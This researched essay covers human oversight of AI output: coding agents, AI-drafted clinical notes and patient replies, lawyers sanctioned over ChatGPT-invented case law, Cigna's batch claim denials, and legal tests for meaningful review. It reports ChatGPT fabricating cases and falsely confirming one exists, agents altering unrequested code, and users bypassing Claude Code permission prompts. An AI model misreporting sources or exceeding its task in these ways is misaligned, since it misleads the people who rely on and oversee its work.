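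Taking part did not help people learn when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as justified only if experts had given the plan the top rating, and distrust as justified if they had not. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled users into trusting the agent when it was wrong. A better display made people more confident in the Microsoft study, while involvement made them less confident in this one, but neither made them clearly better at telling good work from bad.

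### What developers inspect

Participants in an experiment know that their job is to review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu instead interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they do in ordinary work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put much of their effort into preparation, which included writing standing instructions, listing forbidden actions, agreeing on a plan and splitting the work into small pieces they could test separately. Small pieces also finish quickly, which may be why watching seemed unnecessary.

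Afterwards, they relied on shortcuts. Many read the plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. Others assumed the code was correct because it passed the tests, or skimmed the agent's summary and function names. Each shortcut misses a particular kind of error. Reading the plan doesn't show where the agent departed from it, and tests cover only what someone thought to test. If the agent misreads the request and bases both the code and the tests on that misreading, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

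One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". The review was careful, but reviewers can't catch mistakes they lack the knowledge to recognise. A clearer display might not have helped much.

Another developer asks the agent to draw a diagram of how data flows through a large pull request. This resembles Wu and colleagues' workflow view, except that the agent under review draws the diagram. A language model also draws the diagram in Wu and colleagues' system, but it can use only operations that match the logged actions. That limits how much it can invent, though it can still connect the operations wrongly.

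Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these habits are necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, "not lazy shortcuts". The developers' complaints support this, since an agent that fixes one problem may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again. But the interviews didn't measure how many errors each habit lets through, so we can't tell from them which shortcuts are good enough. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works. So thorough review is possible for some work, at least when a developer's standing with colleagues depends on it.

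### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays are needed but not enough, because the person looking at them may be losing the abilities that oversight requires. A supervisor needs to pay attention, keep track of what the agent is doing and know the field. Delegating the work gives her fewer chances to look for evidence or weigh alternatives. Their conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise agents.

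Their paper presents no new experiment and relies on other studies. Those studies give fairly direct evidence that people take shortcuts when they review agents, although some of it comes from the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is less direct. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but supervising an agent is a different task, and the researchers themselves call this initial evidence. The experiments described above could not detect a gradual loss because they did not follow participants over months. The argument is plausible but unproven for people who supervise agents.

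Their remedies are also proposals, many of them adapted from research on older forms of automation. Some deliberately slow the reviewer down, for example by having her record her own answer before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change her mind before she approves a consequential action. Others make better use of her attention by grouping related actions into one review and letting software check whatever needs no judgement. Employers could also schedule regular work without AI, rotate reviewers, drop output targets and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving.

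Recording an answer first may be weak protection, since most of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment who had stated the opposite preference still switched to the agent's choice. With a record, a colleague could at least see that they had changed their minds and ask why.

### What friction costs

Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how much time their remedies would take. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a remedy adds $m$ minutes to every review, a share $e$ of the agent's results are wrong, and the remedy raises the detection rate by $\Delta d$. If a missed error costs the firm the equivalent of $H$ minutes of work, the remedy is worthwhile when

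$$e \times \Delta d \times H > m$$

In a hypothetical case, one result in ten is wrong, and two additional minutes per review raise the detection rate by ten percentage points. The firm then catches one more error per hundred reviews and spends 200 more minutes on them, so the extra time is worthwhile only if a missed error causes more than 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. If the agent improves until only one result in a hundred is wrong, that threshold rises to more than 33 hours.

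This makes friction hardest to justify when the agent is reliable, which is also when a reviewer is most likely to stop paying attention. A firm can partly avoid the problem by adding friction only to decisions where a mistake would be very expensive, such as a large payment. For a routine monthly report, accepting some errors may be cheaper.

Users may also avoid these checks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and many Claude Code users had already found ways around its permission prompts. People are more likely to keep using grouped reviews and automatic checks because these can save time.

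Some friction also takes only a minute. Before opening the agent's report, the sales manager could write down what she expects for each region. She would probably remember the cancelled order in the north, which would give her a reason to question the growth figure.

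## Doctors signing text drafted by AI

A doctor who reviews AI-drafted consultation notes or AI-drafted replies to patients' messages is working in the checkpoint pattern, with output review as the checkpoint. She already knows what to expect in a note because she spoke to the patient, often only minutes earlier, whereas the sales manager would have to write her expectations down. The doctor can check much less of a reply from memory, since she may not have seen that patient for a year.

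### From recording to signature

A visit note records what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what should happen next. Products called ambient scribes draft it from a recording of the conversation. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, patients at the University of Wisconsin's clinics consent as part of routine care. The doctor records the visit on her phone, software turns the speech into text, and a language model drafts the note. She then corrects and signs it. In the emergency department studied in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), physicians also attest that they have reviewed the draft.

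Suppose a man with a sore knee mentions that ibuprofen upset his stomach. If the draft names the wrong knee, the doctor will probably notice, because she has just examined the right one. If the draft leaves out the stomach trouble, nothing on the page looks wrong, so she has to remember it herself. If she doesn't, a colleague who relies on the note may prescribe a similar painkiller. She is also more likely to catch mistakes straight after the visit than in the evening, when she has twenty notes to sign. The recording captures only what someone said aloud, so a swelling that she felt but didn't mention will be missing unless she adds it.

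When a patient sends a message through a hospital's online portal, a language model drafts a reply before the doctor opens the message. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a New York system in which doctors could start from the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply window.

The patient information available to the model depends on the hospital. In the primary-care setting of *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the model had the patient's medication list but not the notes from earlier visits. Suppose a patient there asks whether to keep taking a blood-pressure tablet that makes her dizzy. The tablet is on her list, so the draft tells her to keep taking it and drink more water. But last week the doctor's colleague wrote in a visit note that the patient should halve the dose. The doctor reviewing the draft was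 not at that visit and will catch the mistake only by opening the record. In that study, 40% of 139 drafts had shortcomings in the information they gave the patient, and 37% had shortcomings in how they asked for more information.

### Two randomised trials of drafted notes

The strongest evidence on ambient scribes comes from two trials in the journal *NEJM AI*. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to three groups for two months. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla, and the third worked as usual.

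*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the Wisconsin trial, which tested a product from the company Abridge with 66 practitioners, most of them physicians. Everyone eventually got the tool, but in three randomly assigned waves, so the researchers could compare practitioners who had it with those still waiting.

| | UCLA: DAX Copilot | UCLA: Nabla | Wisconsin: Abridge |
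|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | 34% of visits | 30% of visits | 71% of notes (median) |
| Time spent on notes | No significant change (−1.7%) | −9.5% | About 20 minutes less per day |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.23 on the same scale, borderline | −0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The UCLA savings are far below the average gain of 66% that Pereira and colleagues report for successful clinical documentation projects, partly because the UCLA researchers counted every physician who was offered a tool, however little they used it. If Nabla saved no time in the 70% of visits where physicians didn't use it, its average saving of 9.5% works out to roughly 32% in the visits where they did. The same calculation for DAX Copilot gives 5%. Physicians probably used the tools where they worked best, so using Nabla in every visit might not save 32%.

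The Wisconsin saving remained after the researchers removed extreme values caused by how they had processed the usage data, but an apparent reduction in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant.

How much time an AI scribe saves also depends on who wrote the notes before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. In Preiksaitis and colleagues' emergency department, by contrast, physicians spent 28% less time on documentation during the shift with the AI scribe than with standard methods, though they used it in only 11% of cases, mostly less urgent ones. A hospital that replaces human scribes could save money but give its doctors more work. The Wisconsin health system saved $4.4 million by cutting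 the number of practitioners who use virtual scribes from 250 to 35.

The burnout results look better than the time savings. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points, which missed the strict threshold the trial used because it had two main outcomes. Participants in both trials knew whether they had the tool, and the Wisconsin trial accepted only people willing to use it, so some of the improvement in their survey answers may reflect their hopes for the tool. The improvement did not noticeably fade over the 24 weeks, though it might have if novelty fully explained it.

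Other studies are less encouraging. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, found no change in burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, estimates a small average saving in documentation time, but the margin of error runs from a large saving to a sizeable increase.

### Errors that doctors notice in notes

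Physicians in both UCLA groups that used a scribe reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common. There was one mild safety event. The survey includes only the errors that physicians noticed, and they are most likely to miss omissions, so it can't show what share of errors they caught.

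The Wisconsin team had a language model score 7,966 notes. The notes averaged 4.99 out of 5 for comprehensibility and 4.44 for accuracy, and the accuracy scores varied much more from note to note. Almost every note read well, including the inaccurate ones, so a doctor who skims for awkward passages will find few errors. Her knowledge of how a tool behaves may also go out of date. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor can change the software without notice, so a scribe may work differently in week 15 than in week 2.

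A hospital that wants to know how many errors its doctors correct needs the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note for each visit. Researchers at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne collected all three for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. A hospital could collect them for a small sample of visits and have someone who was not in the room compare the three documents.

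### Replies that take as long as before

AI-drafted replies have saved little time in practice. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, those with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. Physician's Weekly summarises a study by Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts and spent as much time reading and writing as before.

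*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a Dutch hospital, reports that clinicians chose to start from the AI draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept a good part of the draft finished writing sooner than those who started from a blank page or deleted nearly everything. But clinicians also took longer between opening a message and acting on it, which cancelled out the time saved.

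Clinicians don't need to read every draft. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the New York system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. The 75 professionals in the study used 19% of the drafts. NYU Stern reports that response times improved by 7%, so drafts can help some clinicians who ignore most of them.

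Changes to the model's instructions raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%, which suggests that at least some clinicians were judging their quality. Researchers at Dartmouth compared drafts from six models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with replies clinicians had written. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the drafts frequently introduced errors and irrelevant details, and that correcting one could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

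### Planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and gave the drafts to primary-care doctors in a simulation. Most of the doctors left at least one error in the replies they sent.

The doctors had never met these patients and could not rely on memory, so the test was harder than answering a familiar patient but fairly similar to covering a colleague's inbox. They also knew that no real patient would be harmed, which may have made them less careful than they are at work.

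More reading time would not necessarily have helped doctors catch the error in the draft about the blood-pressure tablet, because the error is only apparent when the draft is compared with another document. The longer reading times in San Diego are therefore weak evidence that physicians there caught more errors. Showing the latest visit note beside each piece of advice might help doctors catch more errors than spending another minute on the text would.

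### Less effort in the same time

A doctor who starts with a draft reads and edits instead of writing from scratch. Suppose she needs one minute to read a message and two to write the reply. With a draft, she reads the message for one minute, reads the draft for 45 seconds and spends 75 seconds changing it. Both replies take three minutes, but with the draft she does not have to find the opening sentence or the right tone for a frightened patient. The San Diego physicians valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that many clinicians felt less burdened, although the measured time savings were inconsistent.

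Much of the relief an AI scribe gives doctors comes during the consultation, which logs of writing time don't cover. A doctor with a scribe doesn't have to type while she listens, or remember every detail until she can write it down. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) used trained observers instead of logs to time 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation instead of 5.3, and the clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the time instead of 70%. The total time per patient hardly changed.

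This would explain why UCLA's users of DAX Copilot saved no significant time but rated their task load 40 points lower on a 400-point scale. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, researchers who led a study at five American institutions similarly call the time savings too modest to fully account for the changes in burnout.

Doctors may experience the relief as saved time. *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a San Francisco study in which 86.5% of physicians felt that the scribe reduced their documentation time, but their impressions did not correlate strongly with the records. The programmers METR studied also overestimated their own speed.

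Lower effort is harder to interpret when the concern is oversight, because a doctor's task load falls both when she no longer has to compose sentences, which does no harm, and when she stops checking them. Having less to remember could also make her checking less effective. A doctor who has to remember the remark about ibuprofen until she writes the note is likely to include it, but if she forgets it because the software is recording, she is less likely to notice that the draft left it out. Neither *NEJM AI* trial tested this, but researchers could by asking doctors to list the main points of a visit before they open the draft.

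### Colonoscopists with and without AI

Checking a draft also depends on the doctor's skill, which may decline if AI does part of the work for years. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill.

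In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% for colonoscopies they did without AI. If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

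The study was observational, so the season, a longer trend or a change in who came for the examination could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also using AI for other patients by then, and if they tended to use it for people more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the patient characteristics they had recorded, but they could not adjust for those they had not.

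In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
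|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors seemed to keep part of their gain, but this improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as the later ones being older and more often having symptoms.

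This makes the Polish result look less general but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The software also hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

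Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from noticing what a note leaves out. A doctor with an AI scribe still questions and examines patients all day, so she keeps practising those skills. But she gets less practice at deciding what matters in a visit and putting it into words, and she needs that judgement to see when a draft has the wrong emphasis.

### What readers take from the signature

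A doctor who signs a note takes professional responsibility for all of it, including the sentences she didn't write. John Mafi, the senior researcher on the UCLA trial, calls for "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". Doctors who worked with human scribes had the same responsibility, since they also signed text that somebody else had written.

Colleagues, insurers and billing clerks read a signed note as the doctor's own account. The note looks the same whether she rewrote half of it or glanced at the first line, so reviewers who work from the record can't easily tell how carefully she checked it. In Wisconsin, the billing diagnosis matched the documentation better for AI-drafted notes than for notes people wrote, with average scores of 6.9 and 5.9 out of 10. But this score measures whether the note and the bill agree, so it would still be high if the AI recorded a diagnosis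 the doctor never made and the bill repeated it.

It is less clear whether having to sign makes doctors read more carefully, because neither trial compared doctors who had to sign with doctors who didn't. The doctors in the planted-error study were deciding what to send to a patient, and they still missed some errors.

Patients are the only readers who can compare a visit note with their own memory of the conversation. Common themes in interviews with 20 Wisconsin patients were that the notes were readable and thorough and made the next steps clearer. The man with the sore knee could notice that his note doesn't mention his stomach. The woman with the blood-pressure tablet might remember being told to halve the dose, but because the newer message comes from her doctor, she may well assume the advice has changed.

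## Who answers for the error: court filings, insurance denials and credit scores

Doctors who sign AI-drafted notes and lawyers who sign court filings are responsible for every sentence in them. But a lawyer's opponent is there to find mistakes in the filing, and a judge can question the lawyer about them under oath, so court cases give an unusually detailed record of what people did before they signed. Insurers' doctors and loan officers also sign decisions, in some cases thousands a day, and the people affected rarely learn how closely anyone reviewed their cases.

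### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and he needed earlier decisions to support this. Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) describes what Schwartz did next.

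Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He asked it to argue his point, then to provide supporting case law, and then for more cases. ChatGPT made up the cases. Schwartz quoted from its extracts without having the full text of any of the decisions. He searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he relied on it anyway.

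This is a pure example of the chat pattern. Schwartz chose the tool, wrote every question, read every answer and decided what went into the filing. He also determined what kind of answer he got, because in his research prompts he asked for support for the argument and never asked whether it was right.

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either. He ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted more text from ChatGPT. The supposed *Varghese* decision starts with one man's death, then discusses another man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

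Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the main legal databases. Like the BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4 about its recommendation, he asked the model that had produced the answer instead of checking a source. He knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision.

### The colleague who signed

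Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing. LoDuca testified that he was "looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not look up any of the cases, and nothing suggests that he asked Schwartz about the research. The case therefore also includes a review of AI output by someone who had not chosen the tool, the questions or the text.

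That did not excuse him. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments are sound to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". LoDuca was still responsible despite relying on Schwartz, as was Schwartz despite relying on ChatGPT. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

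Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He imposed the sanctions because he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, based largely on what they did after Avianca raised the problem. They stood by the cases for more than two months, and LoDuca falsely told the court he was on vacation to get more time. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the mistake early. A lawyer is therefore also responsible for correcting an error once someone points it out, and a record of who approved what doesn't cover that responsibility.

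### Sanctions in 2026

Schwartz could claim he did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, but lawyers can hardly claim this now. In February 2026 the same court issued one of the most severe rulings, in a trademark dispute called *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The court ordered him to explain, and his explanation, which also looked AI-generated, contained another false citation, and so did a third filing.

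The lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. A language model can't establish from the brief alone whether a case exists, so it has to look the case up. According to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*, the lawyer blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" (a hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact). Judge Katherine Polk Failla replied that she does not oppose AI in legal research, but had to act against a lawyer who repeatedly refused to verify his filings.

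The judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The lawyer was clearly responsible, but the client, who had not written the brief, received the heaviest penalty.

Three other rulings from 2026 show different ways that checking failed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces part of a New York decision. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in Louisiana, and Khaleej Times' *Lawyer fined $5,000 after filing ChatGPT-made fake testimony in murder case* (2026) describes one in New Mexico.

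| Case | What the lawyer did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| New York, April | Described a "typical" process of manual checks, but never explained where the fake citations came from | $2,500 |
| Louisiana, May | Asked Claude to correct false quotations that a law clerk had caught, then filed the brief without reviewing it | $1,000 and a three-hour course |
| New Mexico, September | Had ChatGPT summarise a murder trial and filed a brief with invented witnesses | $5,000, contempt of court and referral to a disciplinary board |

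In the New York case, the court never found out whether the lawyer had used AI, and it did not need to. She had signed two briefs citing cases that don't exist, which a search of any legal database would have revealed. Courts can assign responsibility quickly for errors like this because they don't have to trace them back through the software.

The Louisiana case shows that a check includes correcting an error as well as catching it. The clerk did the difficult part by catching the error, but the lawyer then asked the system that had made the mistake to fix it. The check was harder in New Mexico. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in a minute or two, but he has to read a long trial record to confirm that a summary of it is right. The New Mexico lawyer's client was serving a life sentence, and a public defender has since taken over the appeal.

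### How many cases there are

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company blog Vaquill, based on a check of the page two days later.

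The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, an increase of about three a day, eDiscovery Today reported in *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). From then until October 2026 it grew by about five cases a day, and growth did not speed up further between May and October.

The total is hard to interpret for the same reason as the revert rate in software. It includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Five new cases a day could mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, that more of them are using AI with the same care, or that judges and opponents have learned to check for fabrications. Charlotin also relies partly on readers to send him cases. Many of the people in the database are litigants representing themselves rather than lawyers.

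Better tools have not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though these systems look up documents before they answer. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer can't treat buying such a product as a substitute for checking its answers.

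It is fair to hold the signer responsible because she controls the work and checking it takes little time compared with writing it. She can choose another tool, ask another question or delete a paragraph. If looking up each of the 60 cases in the *Flycatcher* brief had taken two minutes, the lawyer would have needed two hours. A junior lawyer whose firm doubles her caseload because she now has AI is in a weaker position, because she still signs but no longer has the time to check.

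### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", lists the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a doctor bills for a test that does not match the patient's diagnosis on the list, the software flags the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then signs the denial.

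According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the medical directors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of them told ProPublica. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, another denied more than 80,000, and a third denied more than 63,000.

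At 1.2 seconds per claim, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a doctor had spent ten minutes on each (an invented figure), the total would have been 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 140 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, defended it partly by saying that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

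This checkpoint is an output review in which the reviewer sees almost none of the information she needs. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on their screens, but a medical director who does not open the file cannot notice that a flagged test was justified, however attentive she is.

Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. The software may have matched most claims correctly, and Muney says it stopped payment for care that was unneeded or even harmful. ProPublica also could not establish how many claims the system approved. So the documents show how fast the doctors worked, but not what share of the software's errors they caught.

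### Why a faster check pays

A sales manager who misses an error in her report harms her own company, but when a medical director misses a wrong denial, the patient pays. Cigna, or the employer whose health plan it runs, keeps the money unless the patient appeals. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would.

Suppose the software wrongly denies claims for a $350 test. If 5% of the patients appeal and all of them win, the plan pays an average of $17.50 per test instead of $350, not counting the cost of handling appeals. A careful review would cost the plan money and lead it to pay for more tests. Former executives said that the usual process for denying a claim, involving a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. For inexpensive tests, paying the bill was therefore cheaper than questioning it, until PxDx made denial the cheaper option. When Cigna considered adding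 a nervous system test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

Nick van Terheyden, the patient whose case opens ProPublica's report, is a doctor. His own physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed the diagnosis. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary, in a letter signed by the medical director with the 121,000 denials. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records did not show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

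### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna added that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care.

The company also disputes that the system involves AI. Cigna described PxDx as a simple process "not powered by AI or an algorithm" in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), and repeated in its formal answer to the court that PxDx is not an algorithm (Cigna, 2025). A list that matches procedures to diagnoses is much simpler than a language model. Whether the system counts as AI can matter a good deal for which laws apply. It makes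 little difference to the quality of oversight, because a doctor who signs a batch without opening the files is in the same position whatever produced the batch.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' role in PxDx satisfied this. Drozd disagreed because, in his view, the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

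That sentence is a strong statement against nominal approval, but Drozd was deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so he assumed the patients' allegations were true. No court has yet found that they are. He was also interpreting Cigna's own plans, and if they had promised only that Cigna would decide, the same click might have been enough.

Drozd dismissed the main claims of three of the six plaintiffs because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence that it had. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits. A patient gets a letter with a doctor's name on it whether the doctor studied the file or signed it in a batch with many others.

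By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained in the California case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed about the schedule. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, as Hoff reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The two sides proposed to finish their written arguments on that request in March 2027, and the court's earlier schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

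### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The operator is the person nearest to the accident but had little control over what happened.

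One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to monitoring the automation at that altitude, mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Bainbridge had earlier described how operators who mostly monitor automation can be unprepared to take over when it fails.

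The medical directors fit only part of this description. A doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials a month cannot practically judge each one, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. But unlike pilots with minutes to save an aircraft, these licensed professionals could have opened a few files or objected to the procedure. Former Cigna doctors criticised it to ProPublica, though anonymously.

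The doctors haven't ended up with the blame either. ProPublica named three of them, which surely hurt their reputations, but the lawsuits are against Cigna, and a congressional committee also demanded documents from the company. In Elish's account, the person absorbs blame after a failure, whereas the doctors' signatures mainly helped Cigna beforehand by making the process look acceptable. They let the company argue that a doctor had made the decision, as its plans promised.

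Her idea may fit coding agents better. A user of Claude Code who switches off the permission checks has to accept responsibility for what the agent does without them. If the agent then deletes a shared database, the company that built it can cite that acceptance, and the user's employer can blame the user. The user chose the mode, so the blame is partly fair, but it becomes misplaced if the employer set a target that the user could meet only by turning off the checks.

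*Mata* is not an example of a moral crumple zone. LoDuca took part of the blame for work he hadn't done, but he had the filing and could have looked up any case it cited.

### When a credit score is the decision

Several laws now try to distinguish a real human decision from a signature on a machine's output. The oldest in wide use is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to or that are necessary for a contract. Even then, she normally has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

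A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee confirm every result. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding responsibility, this time from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about her, and she asked the agency how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

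The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the outcome, because SCHUFA would say it had not decided and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

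Under the ruling, the test is how much the score determined the outcome, and having a person at the end of the process does not settle this. This is a better test than whether somebody clicked, but it is hard to apply from outside. A loan officer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be copying it, or she may study every application and find that the score is usually right. As with permission prompts, the rate of agreement doesn't show which she is doing.

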